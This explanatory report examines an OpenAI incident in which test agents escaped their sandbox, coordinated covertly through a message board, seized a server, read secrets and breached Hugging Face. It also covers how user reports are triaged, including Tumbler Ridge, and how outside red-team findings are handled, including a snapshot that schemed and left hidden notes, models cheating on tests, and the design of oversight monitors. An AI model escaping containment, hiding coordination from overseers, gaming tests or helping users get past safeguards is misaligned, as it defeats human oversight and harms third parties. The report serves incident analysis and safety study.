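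Those leaders were dealing with an outage. Heavy agent activity had brought Artifactory down late on 4 July, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the service offline, blocked the known weakness, reported it to the vendor and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents had reached the outside internet again. The rebuild removed the message board from the live service, but OpenAI had preserved the old storage, so investigators may still have been able to read the messages.

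During the intrusion, the agents wrote out much of what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. This clear evidence was available, but OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the test.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a breach. Four days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, which was meant to be a routine request, and learned that it had already replaced two because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The two companies traced the breach to the agents by comparing this evidence.

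The alert of 19 July shows how much can happen before responders stop a test. It came at 12:03 UTC, and they began to stop ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and took control of a machine running Artifactory. The alert concerned unusual requests to an identity system, and responders still had to work out that a test was behind them, so they were not necessarily slow. OpenAI did not end all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family on 29 July.

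### Why the early signals went nowhere

OpenAI's technical report said that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should have" instead, which concedes a failure and not just a missed opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes a stronger claim to OpenAI than it made. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, since the agents got out again even after OpenAI responded on 5 July.

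The explanation OpenAI emphasises is that the behaviour did not fit any existing category. It writes that AI agents can misbehave in new ways that fall between a traditional safety incident and a traditional security incident. This is plausible for the message board, but less so for the forbidden internet access, which a security team can recognise without any theory of AI. The framework OpenAI had published in May also already listed a model "evading the controls of a model developer" under loss of control. So the company's risk policy had a category for this behaviour, but responders apparently had no rule for assigning a strange note on a server to it.

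Split ownership explains more. One team had the May observation, the on-call staff had the June finding, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or its importance. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the investigators' theory that day had been wildly different from what they later learned. When journalists asked why staff who knew about the board had not told him and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that with hindsight the company could have responded earlier. That does not answer the question. The team may have underrated what it saw because it lacked hindsight, but it knew at the time that it had seen something.

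Later disclosures may help explain what happened to the May observation. OpenAI released six more reports of misbehaving models in September, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says OpenAI discovered several of them on 25 May. One involved a model that had used an exposed access key without permission. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, another of the six involved models that used a software repository as a message board. Someone at OpenAI was therefore identifying misbehaviour at almost exactly the time the internal team saw the board. If the team treated the board as one more research finding, nobody may have thought to page the security staff. This is a guess, but it fits the dates and doesn't assume that anyone hid anything.

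The on-call staff's response on 27 June is easier to defend than the critics allow. Agents in ExploitGym are meant to break into software, so a network scan is roughly what one would expect. If, for example, agents leave their permitted limits in 10% of such tests, and scanning alerts occur in 90% of those tests and 45% of the others, then by Bayes' rule an alert raises the probability of an escape only from 10% to 18%. On those figures, letting the run continue looks sensible.

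But OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the rest of its network. If properly contained agents set off this alert in only 2% of tests, the alert raises the probability that containment has failed to 83%. (All these rates are invented.) The estimate therefore depends on whether the responder considers what hacking agents usually do or what these agents should have been able to reach. The responders had already found that the agents were using Artifactory to move through the network, so the higher figure is more accurate. A test designed to produce alarming behaviour can make such behaviour seem normal, much as repeated O-ring damage came to seem normal at NASA.

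The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had signs of a serious compromise, not just a scan. They treated it as a software flaw and reasonably reported and blocked it. But blocking one flaw did not stop the agents from looking for another, and people who did not know about the message board had little reason to expect the agents to do so.

Outsiders judging these decisions in hindsight can't say whether closing the alerts was careless, because they don't know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff closed correctly in May and June. OpenAI can look up the alerts that came to nothing, so its own judgment of what it "should have" done counts for more than its critics' verdicts. After July, OpenAI also searched past activity and found more misses. Reuters reporting carried by CTech described further containment failures, which one source called limited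 in scope, with no agent believed to have left OpenAI's own network.

The three dates have different explanations. The May signal seems never to have reached anyone who could stop the tests. The June signal did reach such people, but they misjudged its severity. In July, the responders saw the damage but didn't know enough to interpret it, although their colleagues did. Both words in California's phrase "ignored or missed" may be partly right, since "ignored" fits the June signal better and "missed" fits the May signal better.

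### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's remedies, most of which it announced in August, mainly address reporting and triage. It expanded its monitoring of training and tests in which models use tools to cover all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model that also played a part in the attack. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its models and its most advanced training runs, and did not cover other runs with tools. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring system flags something worrying. These changes improve reporting, but the monitoring uses computing power and each false alarm takes up staff attention.

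OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The message board would have counted as unauthorised coordination as soon as anyone saw it. With such a list, a responder can escalate a behaviour without first understanding why it matters.

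Triggers also flag harmless cases. OpenAI found that the message boards often began when an agent wrote a note on shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to try out the system, and other agents later found it. A trigger sensitive enough to flag the first message of a board would probably also flag many notes that no other agent reads.

The revised incident response plan will also specify which teams must take part in a response, and who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify an affected party or approve a restart. Bringing alignment researchers and security staff together should help with interpretation, since in July the people with the knowledge were not the people with the authority. Naming who approves a restart would have mattered on 7 July, because OpenAI's report names no one for that decision. The drawback is mostly staff time, since each false alarm will occupy several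 teams instead of one. None of the announced changes to the plan specifies when an incident must go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so selection, the last screen, stays much as it was.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The 30-minute rule now requires staff to pause after a top-priority alert unless they have conclusive proof that it is false. With another 30 minutes allowed for notification, the pause should come within about an hour of detection. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by about 13:03, before agents read OpenAI's secrets at 14:43, according to the log. It would have been too late for Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier.

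Such a rule makes sense when missing a genuine problem would do much more harm than pausing unnecessarily. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, h the harm from letting a genuine problem continue, and c the harm from an unnecessary pause. Pausing is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p exceeds c / (c + h). If a real escape would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, staff should pause whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 1%. Requiring staff to pause unless they have conclusive proof of a false alarm sets this threshold close to zero. That is about right for a possible escape but far too low for a minor oddity, and OpenAI applies the rule only to alerts of the highest priority.

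The number of extra pauses depends on how much responders can establish in half an hour. Suppose 10 of 100 top-priority alerts are genuine. Under a rule that stops a run only on proof of danger, responders who can prove it for 4 of the 10 will stop 4 runs. Under the new rule, responders who can clear 60 of the 90 false alarms in time will pause the other 40 runs, 10 with a genuine problem and 30 without. That is five needless pauses for each extra problem caught. This is well worth it if a pause lasts an afternoon, but if each one delays the company's largest training run by days, managers will feel pressure to declare alerts false. The research teams whose work would be delayed are also among those who judge whether an alert is false.

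Better tools for checking alerts would reduce the disruption from false alarms without weakening the rule. If responders could clear 80 of the 90 false alarms in half an hour, only 10 needless pauses would remain. Tools that stop only the affected work would also help, and OpenAI is building some that can halt tests by workload, type of agent or type of task. It is also working on infrastructure to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

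The rule has a gap, though, because the 30 minutes start only once the system has rated an alert as top priority. The judgment that went wrong on 27 June now happens earlier, when the system rates the alert. If the system or its designers considered a port sweep normal for a hacking test, the alert would get a lower rating and the run could continue as before. A top-priority rating would lead to a different outcome, because the scan was real and nobody could have shown that it was a false alarm. How well the rule works therefore depends heavily on the severity triggers, which OpenAI was still developing when it published its report.

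In September, OpenAI proposed safety documentation that would extend the reversed burden from single alerts to entire training runs. The early guidelines for it include investigating misalignment incidents, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Under such a rule, an unexplained incident could hold up a run even if no alert was active at the time.

### What the monitors have caught since

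OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four automated layers of monitoring that the company had in place by the end of October. The first, which takes the least compute, consists of probes, small detectors that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full record. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares that record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

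Each layer passes on only part of what it receives, so misses can compound along the chain, as they do when people screen reports for one another. OpenAI makes some allowance for this. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, it sets the probes to miss as little as possible, which produces more false alarms, and also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity the probes pass as harmless. This sample lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss, provided that the reviewer recognises the missed activity as harmful.

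Sampling 5% of the unflagged activity works best for catching repeated behaviour. A problem that occurs once in that activity has a 5% chance of being sampled, whereas one that occurs 59 times has a 95% chance of being sampled at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The sample would quickly pick up a busy message board but might miss a single well-judged theft. OpenAI now sends activity from its most advanced reinforcement learning runs straight to the reviewer, without relying on the probes. In August it had described the process as starting with detectors on every token.

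For those runs, the reviewer checks each time an agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which implies that an agent can still work for longer than that without one. The target time for notifying staff starts when the system flags a problem, so more time may have passed since the behaviour began.

One part of the investigating layer looks for security incidents that might require someone to step in, and the other looks for misaligned behaviour worth studying. This division is sensible, but the May observation may have been lost between the same two categories. An agent that leaves a note for a stranger is interesting to researchers and may become a security problem within days, so the two investigators need an easy way to hand cases to each other.

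OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left plenty of time to stop the runs. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the same post, notes that the company ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

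There are other reasons to treat the replay as an optimistic estimate. OpenAI tested the monitors after using what it learned from the investigation to make them better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Thirty hours before the breach would be the evening of 9 July, when an agent got past the network controls, but according to the technical report's log, agents had reached the outside internet almost two days earlier. The published result doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught that earlier episode. The replay also didn't test the responders, who might have judged a July alert as they judged the one in June.

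In September, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during a training run from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the containment. In May, the company had also learned of forbidden internet access from a training environment, and the tests had gone on for weeks.

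That is a large improvement in reporting, and the pause suggests that triage had improved too. But the September alert was easy to judge, because internet traffic from an isolated environment has almost no innocent explanations. The alert was also genuine, so we can't tell from it how often the pause rule stops harmless work. An ambiguous signal like the port sweep, which responders could dismiss as part of the exercise, would be a harder test.

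OpenAI could create that test on purpose. It wrote in November that teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These exercises test containment, but they would also measure how many real problems triage misses if the on-call staff did not know which alerts came from an exercise. By 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training as one way the company measures how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour. A missed alert can therefore let a run continue and also make the model look better behaved than it is.

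Monitors can't replace employees who notice things, as somebody did in May. OpenAI's September disclosure framework lets any employee flag a possible misalignment incident for investigation. Senior safety and alignment leaders receive the reports and decide whether to look further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An employee who saw a message board today could report it without going through the on-call staff or first deciding whether it is a research finding or a security problem.

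According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the framework sorts cases into three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. A case like Hugging Face's would go on this slow track, where a victim has the most to lose from a delay. The incident response plan could set a separate, faster deadline for telling victims. The decision rights that OpenAI promised in August include coordinating such notices, but the company has not announced a time limit for them.

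## How reports about users are triaged

OpenAI's staff also triage reports about people who use ChatGPT, its chatbot. To do this, they have to guess what a stranger might do offline, and the service has hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process that starts with automated systems. Some are classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories, while others compare files with known illegal material. Outsiders can also report an account, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it. Staff investigate a limited number of cases in depth, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies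 the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said in 2025 that, for privacy reasons, it did not refer users to the police when they might harm themselves. ChatGPT directs these users to crisis services instead, and OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's.

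### Why almost every flag is a false alarm

Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning serious violence, and that a classifier flags 95% of those accounts and 1% of all others. Among 10 million accounts, 100 are dangerous, and the classifier flags 95 of them along with about 100,000 harmless ones. A flagged account is 95 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, but the chance is still only about 0.1%.

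In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it has to trade precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) against recall (the share of unsafe conversations that it flags). It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The table continues the example through two more checks, using invented rates. A first reviewer forwards 90% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the harmless ones, and an in-depth investigation forwards 80% and 5%.

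| Stage | Dangerous accounts left | Harmless accounts left | Harmless for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| After the classifier | 95 | 100,000 | 1,053 |
| After the first reviewer | 86 | 1,000 | 12 |
| After the investigation | 68 | 50 | 0.7 |

By the end, more than half of the remaining accounts are dangerous, up from one in 100,000. But the process has missed 32 of the 100 dangerous users, and in 27 of those cases someone at the company had read the conversation and taken no further action. A strict referral rule will therefore produce cases that look inexcusable afterwards, even if reviewers apply it well.

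The best way to ease this trade-off is to use a classifier that flags fewer harmless accounts. In the example, catching every dangerous user would find only five more, whereas cutting the wrong-flag rate to 0.1% would spare reviewers 90,000 cases. OpenAI seems to have made a smaller gain of this kind with images of child sexual abuse. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that a new classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% in early internal tests while finding about as many abusive images as before.

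### What the published numbers leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI also didn't say how many conversations the referrals came from. The same total could mean that it referred 200 of 250 serious cases or 200 of 20,000. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support.

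OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular measures. Referral counts would be more informative if OpenAI also published how many cases reached in-depth investigation and how many of those it closed.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, although OpenAI notes that several can concern the same user. This is more than 300 times the rate of police referrals for violence. Much of the difference is probably because a reviewer can check whether an image shows abuse, while a referral for violence depends on predicting what someone will do.

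Authorities also request data from OpenAI, and these requests are easy to confuse with referrals. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the following six months.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a user named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian authorities, but management decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

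OpenAI banned the school shooting suspect's account. After the attack, it told reporters that its threshold for referring a user to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning (The Independent, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*).

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the nearby school before killing herself. Police say she wounded 25 others, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

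OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. When the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this on 26 February in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger automated flags. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new rules.

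According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments. In April Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* noted that OpenAI's account of its safety procedures, published within days of the apology, did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

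The threshold could have produced this outcome even if everyone applied it correctly. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. A rule that requires imminence will miss people who talk about violence long before they commit it. The flexible criteria relax the requirement for an explicit plan, but the risk must still be imminent.

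OpenAI also lacked facts that the police had. Mint's *Canada school shooting* reports that officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, had apprehended Van Rootselaar more than once for assessment, and had confiscated guns that the household later got back. If the chats alone had implied a 1% chance of violence, and such a history were 20 times as common among future attackers as among other people who write such things, someone who saw both would put the chance at about 17%. (Both figures are invented, and the calculation treats the two kinds of evidence as independent.) OpenAI's reviewers can't make that calculation without the police history, which is an argument for referring some cases that look weak from the chats alone. A referral still might not have prevented the attack, since the police already knew a good deal.

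O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". She does not quite say that the new criteria took effect before 10 February, but if they did, OpenAI had a closed case on file that it would have referred to the police under the rules then in force. OpenAI would need a lot of staff time to reread every old case, but it should need little to reread those that had ended in a ban for violence and a debate about calling the police.

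She also knew how the case had ended when she said OpenAI would now refer the account. OpenAI could test her claim by mixing this case with other old ones and giving them to reviewers who don't know how any of them ended. The new rule would be a clear improvement if the reviewers referred this account and only a handful of others, but if they referred thousands, the police might not have had time for this one.

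Later reports concern what ChatGPT told her. In September the magazine Mother Jones, without disclosing its sources, published what it said were excerpts from the conversations. It reported that her first account was shut down after she asked about mass killings at a real shopping mall, and that on her second, ChatGPT advised her to avoid real locations and present her questions as fiction, then described how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment when CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarised the article. A second Mother Jones report in November said the chatbot had advised her on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device.

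No court or inquiry is known to have ruled on OpenAI's decision. British Columbia sued the company in California in September for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Survivors and witnesses have also sued. The RCMP was still investigating the shooting at the end of September. After the province then elected a new government, the outgoing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called on it in November to continue the lawsuit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

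### The case for a high threshold

If OpenAI responded to Tumbler Ridge by referring everyone who worries a reviewer to the police, the police could not investigate them all properly, and the real cases would be hard to find. If it had 800 million users and referred everyone the first reviewer in the example above did not clear, it would hand over about 87,000 names. About 80,000 would belong to harmless people, such as novelists, gamers and people describing violent thoughts they will never act on.

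A wrong referral can also do serious damage. Rijo describes a case that OpenAI gives as an example of a successful referral. OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have saved the boy's life, but if the man is innocent, it wrongly took away his freedom for almost two months.

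People tell ChatGPT things they would tell few others, and some would stop if they expected a visit from the police. This would harm safety as well as privacy, because the chatbot could no longer steer them towards help. When OpenAI described its referral policy in 2025, Futurism also warned that a malicious user could pose as someone else and make threats to send armed police to that person's door.

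These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that OpenAI should set the threshold. Canadian privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information when it believes there is a risk of significant harm, but leaves the decision to the company. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Global News that the case was another sign of the risk of letting AI developers decide for themselves what counts as an appropriate safety framework.

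Responses that do less harm when they are wrong can have a lower threshold. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and that repeated cases might lead to a temporary pause of the account. Wrongly ending a novelist's chat does much less harm than sending a police officer to see them. OpenAI is also restricting detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for every user, whatever their age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This limit doesn't require identifying dangerous users, but it will also restrict historians and journalists.

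### From a bad conversation to evidence about the model

A reviewer who asks whether a user is dangerous may learn little about whether the model behaved badly. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT explained how to get around its own safeguards. If it did, that was a serious fault in the model, whoever the user was. If the user had been a harmless teenager writing a horror story, a reviewer could have correctly closed the case as low risk, and the fault might have gone unrecorded.

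In its April account of its procedures, OpenAI says that it strengthens its models in response to "observed usage". It describes in some detail how a case reaches the police, but it doesn't describe any step at which a reviewer passes a bad reply to the people who train the model, though such a step may exist. Without one, a ban closes the user's account but leaves the model unchanged, and the same person can use it again under a new account.

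The easiest response for a company to offer is action against the user's account. In April 2026 a plaintiff in California asked a court for urgent protection from a ChatGPT user. OpenAI's lawyers agreed to suspend the account while the company reviewed the case, but did not commit to notifying other victims or working with the police, according to her *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

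Even when a bad reply reaches the right team, one conversation shows only that the model can fail. To decide whether to change the model, staff need to know how often it fails in similar conversations and whether an earlier version did better. Three harmful replies in ten such conversations would be alarming, while three in 100,000 might be close to the best achievable.

OpenAI's October 2025 post describes how the company goes from finding individual cases of harm to measuring how common they are. Staff define a type of harm and write a detailed guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy, describing what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. They measure how often these conversations occur, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and measure again. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to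 its standard safety tests for future models, so harms first seen in individual conversations could count against a release.

A report of harm that fits no category is likely to wait longer. Danger that builds up over many messages is one example, because a classifier may rate each message as harmless. In May 2026 OpenAI described a change meant to help ChatGPT recognise such risks, starting with self-harm and harm to others.

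### How many users show signs of a crisis

In the October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated how many people show signs of distress in their conversations. The last column applies those estimates to the roughly 800 million weekly users that The Decoder assumed.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
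| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI produced these figures by applying its taxonomies to real traffic. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. For example, if its method wrongly flagged 0.05% of unaffected users and caught 80% of affected ones, the true share for psychosis and mania would be about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. If the method wrongly flagged nobody but missed half of those affected, the true share would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people. OpenAI did not publish error rates that would narrow this range.

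More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, for example by writing model answers and rating responses. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This agreement rate measures how hard it is to judge ChatGPT's replies, but it doesn't directly measure how well OpenAI identifies users in crisis.

The estimates show that even a rare failure could affect many people, but they don't show that ChatGPT causes distress. Platformer cited figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A service with this many users would have some users in crisis even if it helped every one of them. For Platformer, the open question was how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions, particularly when they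 flatter users, as ChatGPT did after an update in April 2025. Answering it would require a comparison, such as tracking how similar users fare over several months with different versions of the model.

OpenAI compared versions of the model only on how well they responded. It estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave undesirable replies 65% less often than an earlier version of GPT-5 in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations on the subject found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. Heise's *ChatGPT* found the choice of different baselines unclear.

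The 65% reduction also has no published baseline. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent had been getting a bad reply each week, 42,000 still would after the update, but if 2% had, 8,400 would. OpenAI could publish the underlying rate and repeat the measurement for each new model. It has warned that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing, but it could make them comparable by also using each new method on a stored sample of old conversations.

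## How red-team and outside test findings are scoped, graded and passed on

Testers try to find a model's faults before its users do. Some work for the developer, and others for government institutes, specialist companies or universities. The developer usually chooses which version of the model outsiders test and how long they have it. It also decides how to describe their findings in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The table follows a finding through these choices. Arrangements vary between tests, so the middle column gives only the usual case.

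| Stage | Who usually decides | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to test | Developer, sometimes with the tester | Harms that nobody chose to look for |
| Checkpoint supplied | Developer | Faults that appear only in a later version |
| Days allowed | Developer | Rare failures, and ones that take long to reach |
| Safeguards on or off | Both | Faults in the model that working safeguards hide |
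| Effort to draw out abilities | Tester, within the time and budget | Abilities that need better tools or more attempts |
| Write-up | Tester, sometimes after the developer's review | Confidential details, and doubts about the method |
| Severity grade | Tester, then developer | Flaws that look harmless on their own |
| Reply | Developer | Findings it attributes to a fault it has since fixed |
| System card | Developer | Comparisons, caveats and the tester's advice |

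### The model, the days and the rules

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats post-release monitoring as a better way to address much harmful manipulation than pre-release testing. It estimates the severity and probability of harm in advance only for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a tester showed that an unreleased model could run a persuasive influence campaign, OpenAI would have no settled scale for grading the result.

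Testers also tend to look for failures that have happened before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, based a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on recent incidents in which models had attacked real software projects. This method is productive, since AISI found the behaviour in Astra too. But AISI calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and open question, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

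The choice of checkpoint mattered in the best-known dispute of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early snapshot of the model, even for use inside Anthropic. Apollo gave this advice because the snapshot schemed and deceived so often in tests where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. The snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, though these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

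Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice. It replied that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early snapshots, and that the cause was largely an excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions, which later training had mostly corrected. It released the model the same day it published the card. Anthropic may well be right, but the evidence for the correction came only from its own tests, while an outside tester had also found the original problem. A developer can easily dismiss a bad result from an early checkpoint as out of date, or assume that a good one still holds. It needs to retest the final version to know whether either judgement is justified.

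In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the period for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which was due out that spring. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR noted in its published o3 results that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around it.

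Automation answers part of this complaint well, because a program can run thousands of tests in a day. It helps less when a tester sees something odd and needs to work out what to try next. Tests of the newest models can also take a long time. In AISI's Zero Energy exercise, a model tries to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Apollo had Astra for three days. In that time, a tester could start many such runs in parallel but finish only one round.

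Testers leave a model's safeguards on to learn what an ordinary attacker would face, or turn them off to learn what the model would do if the safeguards failed. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the programs meant to block hacking, to learn what it would do without them. Such permissive conditions carry risk. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. OpenAI explained that AISI had given the agents live internet access and named the networks they could attack, but had not told them what they were allowed to do on the internet.

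A test result also depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one attempt as a lower bound. In the Zero Energy exercise, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. But a mistake in the network's setup gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended, so the result could also overstate their ability.

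Models also sometimes cheat on tests. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs of AISI's cyber tests, and the lowest rate among the five models was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A tester measuring ability has good reason to discard these runs as invalid, but they are the most useful runs for judging whether a model respects limits. They could easily be lost if two teams each leave them out to keep their own data set clean.

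### What a clean result can show

If testers run a model 300 times and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no more than about 1%, but not that it is zero. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of 300 clean runs, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this 95% upper limit, which is about 0.1% for 3,000 runs.

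A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were attacks on somebody's server.

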